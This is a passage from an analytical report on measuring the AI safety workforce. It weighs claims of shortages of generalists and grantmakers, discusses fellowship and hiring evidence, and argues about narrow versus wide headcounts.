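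Green-Lowe included only people who seemed to support "some type of proactive AI governance" and left out anyone who wanted companies to decide everything for themselves. This rule could still include a company lobbyist who fights a strict state law while supporting a mild federal one, because it is based on people's general views rather than their positions on particular bills.

The case against counting company lobbyists is stronger for any total meant to show how neglected the problem is. Their motives are hard to verify, and even a sincere lobbyist has to argue for the employer's position. Company policy staff who write or enforce internal safety rules should count as governance workers, but lobbyists should count only for time spent supporting measures that would reduce the risk. Companies rarely publish that breakdown, so the practical choice is to put their lobbyists in a separate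 row and leave it out of the total. An advocacy group could still use that row to decide how many people it needs, because it shows how many lobbyists the group may face.

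## The claim that generalists are the scarcest workers

In April 2026 Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes, and Constellation, which runs the shared workspace in Berkeley, argued that the field's biggest talent gap had shifted from researchers to generalists. Their generalists included programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. They estimated that the field had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. About 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, while seven programmes for other roles would train about 300. A research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, but many non-research vacancies attracted five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people applied.

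The evidence behind these figures varies. Kairos and Constellation built the fellowship estimates from public and private data, partly by extrapolating from 2024, but gave no source for the headcounts. The hiring figures come from their own recruitment and from conversations with about 30 senior people over six months. Kairos and Constellation didn't name the employers because they hadn't asked permission.

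They argued that the field had enough money and ideas but too few people to turn them into working projects, not that a generalist does more good than a researcher. They expected donations to grow a good deal over the next two or three years, which would widen the gap, and thought AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work.

### Where the line falls

Kairos and Constellation divided research from everything else, so people preparing for policy careers ended up on both sides.

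| Subject | Counted as research fellowships | Counted as non-research programmes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI policy and governance | GovAI, IAPS | Horizon (US), Talos (EU) |
| Technical safety | MATS, LASR Labs and others | None |
| Journalism and communication | None | Tarbell, Frame |
| Founding organisations | None | Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab |
| University groups | None | Pathfinder |

An IAPS policy fellow and a Horizon fellow might later apply for the same job in Washington, but only the Horizon fellow is among the 300.

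McAleese's 2025 split of roughly 600 technical to 500 non-technical FTE counts governance researchers as non-technical, so it doesn't contradict a ratio of a few thousand to a few hundred. If the 404 FTE at McAleese's governance, research and forecasting organisations are counted with the technical staff, the split becomes about 1,010 to 85, or 12 to one. Moving the 53 FTE at field-building organisations from the technical to the non-technical side lowers it to about seven to one. Both ratios are rough because the governance group isn't all researchers, but the split can be nearly even or very lopsided depending on how these groups are classified.

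It is also unclear who belongs to the "few hundred". Hilton estimated that there were about 800 support staff in 2022, when the field was much smaller. That estimate was probably too high, but Kairos and Constellation may also have left out accountants and lawyers, whom they didn't consider scarce.

The count of 300 non-research fellows may overstate how many people are preparing for non-research careers. Kairos runs both SPAR, which is counted as research, and Pathfinder, which supports organisers of university groups and is counted as non-research. Later in 2026, Kairos reported that Pathfinder had over 100 organisers a semester. Two semesters with different organisers would account for about 200 of the 300. Since most Pathfinder fellows intend to become researchers, the number preparing for non-research careers could be little more than 100.

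The research total may also be too high, because new researchers often go through SPAR and then MATS and could be counted twice. SPAR alone expected to take well over 500 people in its latest round.

### Operations jobs that outsiders can fill

Kairos and Constellation divided operations jobs into two kinds to explain why a post with hundreds of applicants can still be hard to fill. "Hard ops" includes finance, legal work and human resources, which an experienced professional can usually do without knowing much about AI safety. "Soft ops" includes programme management, talent management and general posts, which they argued require real commitment to the mission and a detailed understanding of the field.

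The imagined nonprofit's finance officer pays the summer fellows the same way whatever they study. The fellowship manager has to decide which fellows and mentors to admit, and a manager who can't tell a promising research topic from a fashionable one could choose badly. On this account, only the fellowship manager is hard to replace, although both are generalists in the broad sense.

An operations worker at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects disagreed, saying that a good programme manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, whereas management skills are much harder to teach. One of the people who made the April argument replied that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week. They said that newcomers to AI safety tend to start with the wrong priorities, and that correcting those priorities can take months and often fails. They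 conceded that larger organisations, with more specialised jobs, could hire more people from outside.

There are a few examples on each side and no systematic data. The people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, came from outside the field. According to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a BlueDot Impact panel, the manager had worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and the Singaporean government. That fits the distinction, since human resources is hard ops. Another example fits less well. A senior professional with no background in AI safety took a job managing a different organisation's relations with outside institutions, learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more effective.

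Kairos and Constellation counted only people who already had the necessary knowledge, so their figure of zero to five applicants could greatly understate the number of viable candidates if outsiders can learn quickly. Suppose 300 people apply to be the nonprofit's fellowship manager. Three know AI safety well and meet every other requirement, while 40 have run good fellowships in other fields. The nonprofit has 43 candidates if those 40 could learn what they need in a month, but only three if most of them would still be making poor decisions after a year.

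### Why entry programmes favour researchers

By 2025, complaints that entry programmes favoured researchers were common. One graduate of a selective fellowship for school-age students had spent six months applying to further programmes without success. The graduate found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, but only three were for non-researchers, and none accepted more than 2% of applicants.

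The graduate argued that the field selects people for research ability and then gives many of them other work. If research fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, someone at the 94th percentile in research ability does not get a place. The same person might be at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy, but would have few chances to show it. Many of those who lobby, campaign or run organisations entered the field as researchers and may not be using their strongest skill.

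That could well happen, but nobody has compared how former researchers and other people perform in these jobs. An experienced hiring manager also objected to part of the argument, saying they would choose a former research fellow over a technology manager with an MBA for a senior management job, because management is easier to teach than the technical understanding needed to set priorities. A former civil servant reported the same experience. Their point is a good one for people who manage research, but it doesn't apply much to recruiters or event organisers.

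Kairos and Constellation added that generalists have no equivalent of the researcher's usual route from an introductory course through a series of fellowships to a junior post. Organisations won't give critical operations jobs to untested beginners, who have nowhere to prove themselves. In the past, people could do so by starting their own projects, but the field now has more established institutions and fewer obvious gaps.

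This explains why competent people might not get in, but it doesn't show that few want to. An acceptance rate of 2% means at least 50 applicants for each place. Training places for non-researchers were clearly scarce in 2025, and the rejected applicants may have included many capable people.

Programmes have begun to respond. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 fellowship, and early-career generalists set up Gen Stream, a one-week pilot in London. The estimate of 300 non-research fellows predates both.

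### One field-builder and many careers

80,000 Hours makes a separate case for field-building, based on how much one worker can achieve. Its main example is BlueDot Impact, which has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for about 100 careers, or about 14 for each of the seven staff in the example.

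The 10% is an assumption. At 1%, BlueDot would deserve credit for ten careers, or about 1.4 per staff member. With the team of 20 that BlueDot reported in 2026, even 100 careers would be only five each. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the calculation omits the work of course facilitators, students who will join the field later and former students who will leave it. The earlier comparison with McAleese's total also casts doubt on the figure of nearly 1,000.

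Some survey evidence supports a large effect from field-building. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. But some of them would have entered the field anyway.

The multiplier argument is also in tension with the April claim. Kairos and Constellation thought that extra researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%. If a research post already has dozens of qualified applicants, a field-builder's former student who takes it may displace someone almost as good. A field-builder who produces ordinary researchers then has a small multiplier, however many they train. 80,000 Hours partly answers this by arguing that the best workers are far more productive than their peers, so finding one is worth a lot. Field-builders who train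 other generalists would also avoid this problem, if generalists are as scarce as Kairos and Constellation believe.

A job can be valuable without being hard to fill. To judge how hard field-building jobs are to fill, 80,000 Hours relies on conversations with leaders across the field, who broadly agreed that good field-builders are hard to hire. Thousands of people applied for one round of IAPS's policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it, which IAPS was trying to fill at the same time.

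The IAPS example is useful because it compares two openings at one organisation. Much of the rest overlaps with the April argument. 80,000 Hours repeats the estimates of research and non-research fellows from Kairos and Constellation, and thanks Neav Topaz for comments on a draft. Topaz co-founded and co-directs Kairos, and co-wrote the April argument.

### Small numbers and real shortages

Having few generalists is weak evidence of a shortage, since a nonprofit with only one finance officer may not need another. A ratio of ten researchers to one generalist could be about right or far too high, depending on how much useful generalist work is going undone.

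The number of trainees isn't much better evidence. The 300 non-research fellows make up 11 to 13% of the fellows Kairos and Constellation expected in 2026. If "a few thousand" researchers means 3,000 and "a few hundred" others means 300, non-research staff make up 9% of the workforce. On those figures, the field trains slightly more people per existing job for non-research roles than for research roles.

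Generalists can also learn much of their work elsewhere. Businesses, charities and governments train large numbers of managers and recruiters, but few employers outside the field train alignment researchers. We should therefore expect AI safety to have more fellowships for researchers than for generalists. The small number of non-research fellowship places is a problem only if people need them to learn about the field.

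Vacancies are the most direct evidence of a shortage, provided that employers offer reasonable pay and consider everyone who could do the job. No one has published a list of AI safety vacancies showing how long each stayed open, what it paid and how many competent people applied. Kairos and Constellation's figure of zero to five qualified applicants is the closest available.

Pay should also rise when workers are scarce. 80,000 Hours reports that the median field-building job pays less than the median technical one. This is only weak evidence against field-builders being harder to find, because AI companies bid up the pay of technical staff and nonprofits may be slow to raise salaries. Kairos now offers its generalists $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, but without earlier figures we can't tell whether pay is rising.

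Kairos's own growth counts slightly against its claim. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the time it announced ten open roles later that year, so at least one employer could hire generalists quickly. But Kairos meets an unusual number of candidates through its programmes, so a small research group might find hiring much harder.

### What employers reported

Two generalists who were trying to enter AI safety approached about 20 organisations in 2026 to ask about hiring. Their first findings drew on seven interviews, two with the same person, and one written response. This very small sample came mostly from field-building and governance organisations. They acknowledged that their own job searches made them more likely to see a gap. But they worked independently of Kairos and Constellation, and learned of the April argument only when their draft was nearly finished.

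The reported shortage is uneven. A recruiter said that about half of the roles they filled in a year were close to operations. But a leader at a small, established research organisation said that finding such staff was not one of its main problems, and that it had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral. Organisations with good contacts may not notice a shortage that is severe for those without them.

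Several participants thought there were plenty of motivated junior generalists, and that the shortage was of senior people with years of experience in management, government or communications. If so, "generalist" is too broad a name for the scarce group, just as "governance worker" was too broad a name for experienced lobbyists.

The same pair then interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects post. One hiring manager said each round produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance immediately, far more than the zero to five that Kairos and Constellation described. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate did very well.

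These accounts can all be true. Twenty people may look good on paper and only two may do well in a trial, and employers may call either group "qualified". Some employers also preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. That can be sensible in a small organisation, but it produces a long vacancy even when someone adequate has applied.

Employers also disagreed about what they were looking for. Some put commitment to the mission first, while others put professional skill first, reasoning that few people would apply without caring about the field. A former government manager could be a strong candidate at one organisation and fail the first screening at another.

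### What applicants reported

Generalists can still struggle to find paid work in AI safety. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to move into the field from freelance web design. Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website as a volunteer, took courses, had two career advice calls and went to a conference in London. Advisers kept saying that the field needed these skills. By June, Marais had promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

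A commenter called DW11, who works in communications, replied that if demand were truly huge, people wouldn't have to do months of unpaid work, and suggested at least saying that the field lacks *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how to put that in an advertisement. West said that "senior" might deter talented young people, and that requiring very similar experience would exclude good candidates. Asking trusted contacts for referrals works, West added, but it limits hiring to people already in one's circle.

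Marais's search is only one case, and web design is a narrower trade than programme management. People who found work quickly are also less likely to write about it. Still, several commenters described similar searches. One was an events and programme manager who wanted an operations job, and whose background is much closer to what Kairos and Constellation say the field lacks.

The same frustration came up at BlueDot's panel on 22 May 2026, according to *On revolutionary love in AI safety*. People recently rejected by the Generator Residency, a new programme for generalists, asked how a field so short of talent could be so selective. The panellists advised them on how to stand out from other applicants, which didn't answer the question.

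A reader of that account offered a better explanation. Taking on new people uses the time of those who already know the field, and they have little to spare. In that case the field could have many promising applicants but too few experienced people to supervise them. More applicants wouldn't help, and more junior graduates of training programmes might not help much either.

Strict selection alone therefore can't show whether generalists are scarce. An employer could check whether it is turning away good people by hiring some applicants with strong management experience but little knowledge of AI safety, and comparing their work after six months with that of insiders. No AI safety employer has published such a comparison.

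Most people on both sides of the argument have something at stake. Kairos and Constellation used the claim when they announced the Generator Residency, and Coefficient Giving later gave Kairos $50 million for two years, partly to expand work with generalists. 80,000 Hours, a field-building organisation, recommends the residency to its readers. Rejected applicants have reason to think that employers are too choosy. Having a stake doesn't make anyone wrong, and organisations that screen thousands of applications know things that outsiders don't, but it is a good reason to ask those organisations for vacancy and placement data.

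### The first Generator Residency

The Generator Residency was the first large test of whether a short programme could produce the missing generalists. Kairos and Constellation ran it in Berkeley from June to August 2026. About 1,500 people applied, and 27 took part.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes one resident who became chief of staff for a new organisation and mostly worked on recruitment, another who was chief of staff to the head of the Constellation team that hosts events and visitors, and a third who worked on recruiting and strategy at METR. All three were doing the kind of work that the April argument called scarce, at least temporarily.

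One resident interviewed more than ten managers in the field, found that new managers typically get no training, and started workshops for them. This finding supports the idea that supervision is a bottleneck. Another resident built tools for research on the welfare of AI models and ran experiments, so even a programme for generalists produced some research.

More than half of the residents worked on recruiting, training or placing other people. Two organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering AI safety careers, and another built a shared database of candidates for employers to search. Such projects could have a large effect if the people they reach take useful jobs. But the reader who commented on the BlueDot panel had heard people compare the field to a pyramid scheme, in which the easiest way to get paid is to recruit others who then do the same. The reader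 worried that training programmes would move further away from the work they are meant to support, but didn't think anyone was acting in bad faith.

Kairos has some evidence that its programmes lead to jobs. It identified about 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and manually checked each one. It believes a large fraction of these careers are mostly due to its efforts. The count covers programmes since 2024, most of which serve students and researchers, so it provides little evidence about generalists.

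Kairos calls Generator's first cohort successful but has published no placement figures. The organisers hoped to place a majority of job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months, which gives them until August 2027. A high placement rate would show that employers want people like the residents. To find out whether the residency helped them get those jobs, Kairos would also have to track how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected found similar jobs.

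## The dispute over whether grantmakers are scarce

Grantmakers choose which projects receive a donor's money. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued that the field has too few of them to spend the money available. Muehlhauser is a managing director at Coefficient Giving, which expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main donor alone. A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Even so, Coefficient's hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned.

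Six weeks earlier, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) had estimated that 30 to 60 FTE worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs would raise the figure to between 70 and 90. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

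### Money moved and money added

Coefficient Giving (2026) said in its spring hiring announcement that each grantmaker was responsible for an average of at least $10 million a year, a lower figure than Muehlhauser's $30 million. Both figures could be right, because the budget was growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams. If they give away $1 billion, that is about $23 million each.

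None of these figures measures how much one more grantmaker adds. Suppose a new hire handles $30 million of grants, but $20 million of it consists of renewals that a colleague would otherwise have approved. The hire adds only $10 million of grants, plus whatever the colleague does with the time saved. If Coefficient could have granted that $10 million a year later, leaving the post empty would only have delayed the money. Delay still matters because organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

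Hazell had more direct evidence of a shortage. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Hazell didn't say how many proposals this affected. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, agreed that limited staff had held grantmaking back. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

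### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, commenting under Muehlhauser's post, tested the claim with a headcount. Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's totals to about 1,400 FTE in May 2026 and assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, though there were probably more, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. At an average of ten staff per organisation, a figure Abramovitch got from the chatbot Claude, each grantmaker would have about three organisations. Abramovitch expected a typical grantmaker to handle far more, especially since renewals for established groups such as MATS and Redwood Research should need little review.

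Abramovitch also pointed out that many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. McAleese's 2025 tables list 105 FTE at the leading AI companies and about 150 at public bodies, together 23% of the 1,100. The table below subtracts the same share from Abramovitch's 1,400 and from 3,000, one reading of the often-quoted "few thousand" people in the field.

| Workers counted | 30 grantmakers | 50 grantmakers | 60 grantmakers |
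| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400, everyone | 47 | 28 | 23 |
| 1,400 without company and government staff (about 1,075) | 36 | 22 | 18 |
| 3,000, everyone | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 3,000 without company and government staff (about 2,300) | 77 | 46 | 38 |

Each grantmaker would have fewer than two ten-person organisations at the low end and ten such organisations at the high end. Other for-profit firms, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, would lower the ratios slightly further.

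The number of grantmakers also depends on who counts as one. The figures in Manifund's digest add up to about 140 FTE at 13 funders, but that total includes support staff. Coefficient's 75 FTE, for example, are the 43 people on its grant teams and a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. If all 140 count as grantmakers, the ratio of the 1,400 workers to grantmakers is only ten to one.

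Part-time grantmakers add little to an FTE count, although some control large sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, used 12 part-time recommenders in 2026. It also gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve faster grants.

Counting grants comes closer to measuring workload. Manifund found 232 Coefficient grants in 2025. Split among 43 people, that would be five or six each, and probably more because the teams were smaller then. Whether that is a light load depends on how much work each grant takes. One commenter thought Abramovitch's ratio looked low compared with fields such as space technology, where specialists have to evaluate 75-page applications.

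### People who could work in the field

A Coefficient grantmaker who comments as "cb", and who was not speaking for Muehlhauser, answered that 1,400 was probably too low because McAleese had undercounted staff at AI companies and missed academics. Adding the company staff does little to show that grantmakers are scarce, because those staff don't need grants. Academics matter more, since some of them could use outside funding.

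More importantly, cb replied that Abramovitch had used the wrong denominator. A better one would be the number of people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them, because much of Coefficient's grantmaking brings people into the field. Hazell had similarly told a reader who calculated a ratio of 20 to one that the number of direct workers itself depends on the number of grantmakers.

If they are right, hiring more grantmakers might not change the ratio. Suppose two more join the 50, and their grants let 100 more people work on AI safety. The ratio would go from 28 to about 29, so a reader looking only at the ratio couldn't tell that the new grantmakers had helped.

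Abramovitch still thought the ratio must matter to some extent, because if there were as many grantmakers as other workers, surely everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. Abramovitch also doubted that cb's alternative was useful, because many people would say that nearly anyone could work in the field if funded.

The one-to-one example shows that a field can have too many grantmakers, but 28 to one is far from that. Abramovitch's complaint is fair to cb's wording of the alternative, but the alternative could be usable if it counted only people whose projects a funder would approve given time to review them. Some of the proposals Hazell saw waiting would qualify, and Coefficient could count them.

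### Whether grantmakers should do direct work

According to cb, Coefficient found it harder to evaluate or create good opportunities than to find money for them. Abramovitch replied that this could just mean there was plenty of money, in which case some grantmakers should start doing the work themselves.

Whether grantmakers would do more good through direct work depends on how much of what they fund would have happened anyway. Suppose a worker costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in a year then pays for 100 years of work. If 10% of that work would not have happened otherwise, the grantmaker has added ten years of work, and would have to be ten times as productive as an average grantee to do as much good directly. If the figure is 1%, a grantmaker who is slightly more productive than the average grantee would do more good directly. Abramovitch suspected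 that grantmakers are more talented than the average grantee, but probably not ten times as talented.

That calculation assumes that capable people are waiting to be funded. If they aren't, the extra money may go to weak projects. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought in July that the field had lots of money but few strong applicants. Scher argued that the value of hiring more grantmakers would then depend mostly on whether "active grantmaking" works. Active grantmaking means deciding what project the field needs and then finding someone to lead it, instead of waiting for applications.

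Muehlhauser's case also rests on active grantmaking, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals or renewing grants. Coefficient had shifted towards it because many important gaps had attracted no good applications, and had closed one call for proposals to make room for it. Muehlhauser said the shift had gone well so far. Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient's technical grants, makes the related argument in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that people underrate the job because they think it consists of judging marginal applications, when much of it is getting better ones.

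There are some encouraging examples of active grantmaking. Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship in practical policy skills, and Coefficient funded it. The institute had already considered the idea, but Hazell's advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient also made a good early grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS, but the students had thought of the programme themselves, so this is weaker evidence for active grantmaking.

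People at funders chose these examples, and nobody has published a full list of the projects grantmakers tried to start, including those that failed. Scher found most field-building very hard, and thought active grantmaking probably was too. Without a success rate, it's hard to say whether the next talented person should become a grantmaker or found an organisation. Hazell thought founding a highly ambitious organisation was probably even more neglected than grantmaking. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but argued that grantmakers could find more of them by spending more time searching.

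### Organisations that could take more money

The writer Scott Alexander didn't see why any money should go unspent. He named five organisations, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. This would total $50 million, or 5% of what Coefficient expected to give that year, and require little searching for new projects. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year, though perhaps not on that scale.

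Without discussing specific groups, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It may want a more diverse set of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- More money might do some good there, but less than Coefficient's threshold for return on its spending requires.
- Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the staff to reconsider each grantee every few months.
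- It may be in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant.

Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. Hiring a hundred more grantmakers wouldn't make Coefficient a different funder or raise the return on a grant that falls below the threshold. If most of the gaps Alexander had in mind are of the other kinds, they don't show that Coefficient needs more staff. They also weaken the claim that money is unspent for lack of people, since some of it would be unspent for lack of better projects.

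Alexander also asked how the shortage could be consistent with the way SFF works. SFF's recommenders, who have sometimes included Alexander as a temporary grantmaker, spend a month or two investigating and then move millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient already funded many of the same groups generously, and that in some other cases it had information that made it more doubtful. Muehlhauser added that SFF makes nearly all its grants in response to applications, while most of the new staff time on Muehlhauser's team would go to strategy and to creating projects.

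This explains why temporary recommenders can't replace active grantmakers, but not why Coefficient couldn't use them to clear its queue of applications and renewals. That would give its permanent staff more time to create projects. Another commenter made a similar suggestion, noting that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers.

SFF's 2026 main round is mixed evidence for that idea. It recommended about $63 million in grants to 114 organisations, but its organisers admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays. They later withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, which they said they learned of only after the announcement.

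### Candidates below the bar

Coefficient extended its May deadline because it had too few applications. According to a rejection email that a commenter later posted, more than 1,500 people had applied. The round covered at least ten roles, including some in biosecurity, so there could have been as many as 150 applicants for each. Like the hiring disputes over other non-research staff, this one is mostly about which applicants are good enough.

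Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient didn't make an offer to the runner-up when its first choice said no. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that it wouldn't hire anyone below a high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. For example, if a manager who could move $100 million a year spends a fifth of their time supervising a weaker hire who moves $30 million, Coefficient gains $10 million in grants. If the supervision takes two fifths of the manager's time, Coefficient loses $10 million in grants. The policy makes sense if weaker hires need that much help, but Coefficient hasn't shown that they do.

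Rahman later suggested hiring more managers, who may be the people who are really scarce. Hazell said that Coefficient had little trouble attracting bright young applicants but found it harder to find experienced people who could manage others, set strategy and build teams. Muehlhauser said that some generalist grantmaking jobs suited people straight out of university, but that Coefficient could hire only so many of them before it needed more managers. A total of 30 to 60 grantmakers doesn't distinguish experienced managers from junior staff.

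Hazell also thought Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. Part of the shortage may therefore have been of its own making.

### Giving more without as many new staff

Coefficient's giving grew quickly in 2026 even though it kept saying it lacked staff. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. By September it was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year. Most of the people hired in the round that closed in late May had probably not worked there long enough by August to account for much of the increase.

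Larger grants and a faster process explain some of the growth. Coefficient gave $160 million, about 16% of a billion-dollar budget, to one new organisation, Resolution. It also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved a $10 million grant for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, predicted that doubling annual giving from its 2026 level would require dozens of new grantmakers. That holds only if each grantmaker's output stays roughly fixed, and at Coefficient it seems to have risen considerably within a year. Coefficient still said in September that staff time was the main limit on its impact. Making larger grants more quickly to known organisations does little to help create new ones, which is slow work.

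The faster process could also produce worse grants. One commenter thought Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and that AI grants should be made carefully. Comparing the 2026 grants with earlier ones will take years, and the amounts spent don't show which did more good.

### What delay and vacancy records would add

A ratio of workers to grantmakers can reveal an extreme imbalance and, if measured the same way each year, whether the field is growing faster than the staff who fund it. It doesn't measure how busy those staff are, because two grantmakers with the same ratio of 28 to one can have very different workloads. One might fund 28 people at two institutes on three-year grants and make a renewal decision less than once a year, while the other might fund 28 independent researchers on six-month grants and make 56 decisions a year.

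Records of grant delays would be more useful, especially if funders noted the reason for each delay. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* says evaluations at Coefficient regularly take months. Applications could be waiting for a grantmaker's attention, held up by a slow approval process or missing information from the applicant, and only the wait for a grantmaker is clear evidence of too few grantmakers. SFF took more than five months to publish its recommendations after its 2026 main round closed, but its organisers blamed the process for the delays.

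A commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each application. Publishing the totals would help settle the argument with Alexander. If half of the good proposals Coefficient rejected failed only because nobody had time to evaluate them, the shortage would be serious. If almost all of them fell below its threshold for returns, more grantmakers would help only by finding or creating better projects. It would also help to know how many of the proposals rejected for lack of time found money elsewhere within a year.

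Vacancy records would help, as they would for other non-research jobs. For grantmakers, they should also include the number of candidates who met the bar but turned the job down, because Muehlhauser said that such refusals often left a post empty. Advertised openings alone are a poor guide to scarcity. In mid-October 2026, Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page, a month after Coefficient had said it was hiring aggressively. Coefficient may have filled its posts, run out of managers to supervise new people, or been recruiting through its general expression-of-interest form.

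Coefficient could test whether its bar is too high by giving small budgets, as SFF does with its faster grants, to some of the candidates it narrowly rejects, and comparing their choices with those of its own staff.

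## Arguments for narrow and wide counts

A wide count of everyone who works on AI safety includes a grantmaker who distributes $30 million a year, but a narrow count of technical researchers does not. The narrow count helps readers judge how much research the field can do, and the wide count helps them judge how many people the whole effort takes.

### Counting only technical researchers

The argument for a technical-only count is that it measures a single thing, research capacity, which McAleese wanted to estimate in 2022. McAleese also considered technical research "more clearly defined" than other AI safety work. For someone who wants to know whether the field could run twice as many experiments next year, the number of people who can run experiments is a better starting point than a total that includes lobbyists.

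McAleese also tried to link the number of researchers to their output using Lotka's law, a rule of thumb that many authors publish once and few publish often. If C authors have one post each on the Alignment Forum, then about C / X^2.3 authors have X posts each. With 80 authors at one post, about 16 would have two and six would have three. Doubling the number of authors with one post doubles the number at every other level, so the total number of posts also doubles.

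That result follows from the formula, in which C multiplies everything, so it isn't evidence that 600 researchers get twice as much done as 300. McAleese acknowledged that more posts wouldn't necessarily mean faster progress, and expected extra researchers to help most if they could divide large problems between them. Dividing up a problem takes coordination, which a count of researchers doesn't measure.

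The claim that technical work is easier to define is also weaker than it looks. The top of McAleese's range for technical researchers (99 to 558) was 5.6 times the bottom, compared with 5.0 times for non-technical researchers. Some of the technical uncertainty came from the catch-all row, where the difficulty was finding people rather than deciding who counted. But without the catch-all rows, the top of each range is still nearly five times the bottom. McAleese spent more time on the technical list, which may explain some of the extra confidence in it.

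Technical people also disagree about which work counts. One commenter on the forum post *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* said that probably a few hundred people were doing "direct alignment work", including research on today's models, such as better ways to supervise them and detect dishonesty. Others wanted to count only work that might still apply to AI far more capable than people, and one dismissed adjusting a current model's instructions as irrelevant to such AI. Even a technical-only count could therefore be close to zero or in the hundreds.

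The main objection to a technical-only count is that it misses nontechnical contributions. If a policy analyst and a lobbyist get a new safety test written into law, the count includes only the researchers who invented the test.

### Counting all direct workers

Policy work and advocacy can reduce risk even when nobody discovers anything. A law could make every AI company run a safety test that only the most careful ones run now. It could also slow AI development, leaving more time to make it safe. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Todd names deliberate slowing by regulation as one of the biggest reasons AI might advance less quickly than current trends suggest. A lobbyist who helped to pass such a law might do more good than one more researcher at a well-staffed institute. Leaving that lobbyist out of the count makes the problem look more neglected than it is.

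Deciding whose work is relevant is difficult even at a single institute. In 2022 the Leverhulme Centre's web page listed five people in the relevant area. Mauricio pointed out that McAleese had already counted one of them at another Cambridge centre, and that another didn't seem to focus on safety. That left three, and McAleese settled on four, though another reader could reasonably have chosen two or five.

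Disputes about relevance also arise over technical work, so they are a weaker argument for a technical-only count than they seem. Making a company's current model more honest may teach researchers how to supervise stronger ones, but it also improves the product. The commenters on the alignment post disagreed about whether to count such work.

### Counting everyone

Researchers depend on people who hire them, pay them and fund their work. If the finance officer at the imagined nonprofit left and was not replaced, the fourteen technical researchers might each have to spend half a day a week on invoices and expenses. The nonprofit would then lose 1.4 FTE of research, more than the one unfilled post, but a headcount of its technical researchers would still be 14.

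A narrow count also hides any shortage of support staff, including grantmakers and field-builders. According to the multiplier argument, field-builders bring many others into the field.

However, an all-staff total can rise without any increase in research. If the nonprofit wins a government grant with heavy reporting requirements and hires four administrators, its staff grows by 20%, from 20 to 24, but it still has fourteen technical researchers. The total can also fall while the same work gets done. If the nonprofit replaces its finance officer with an accounting firm, its staff falls from 20 to 19.

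Both problems are manageable if the counter records each person's job. Readers who want a narrow count can then subtract the administrators from a wide one, while a narrow count wouldn't give them the data to add administrators back. That is a good argument for collecting the wide count and publishing it by role. It doesn't justify guessing the number of support staff from a ratio, as Hilton did, because the guess adds no information about how many there are.

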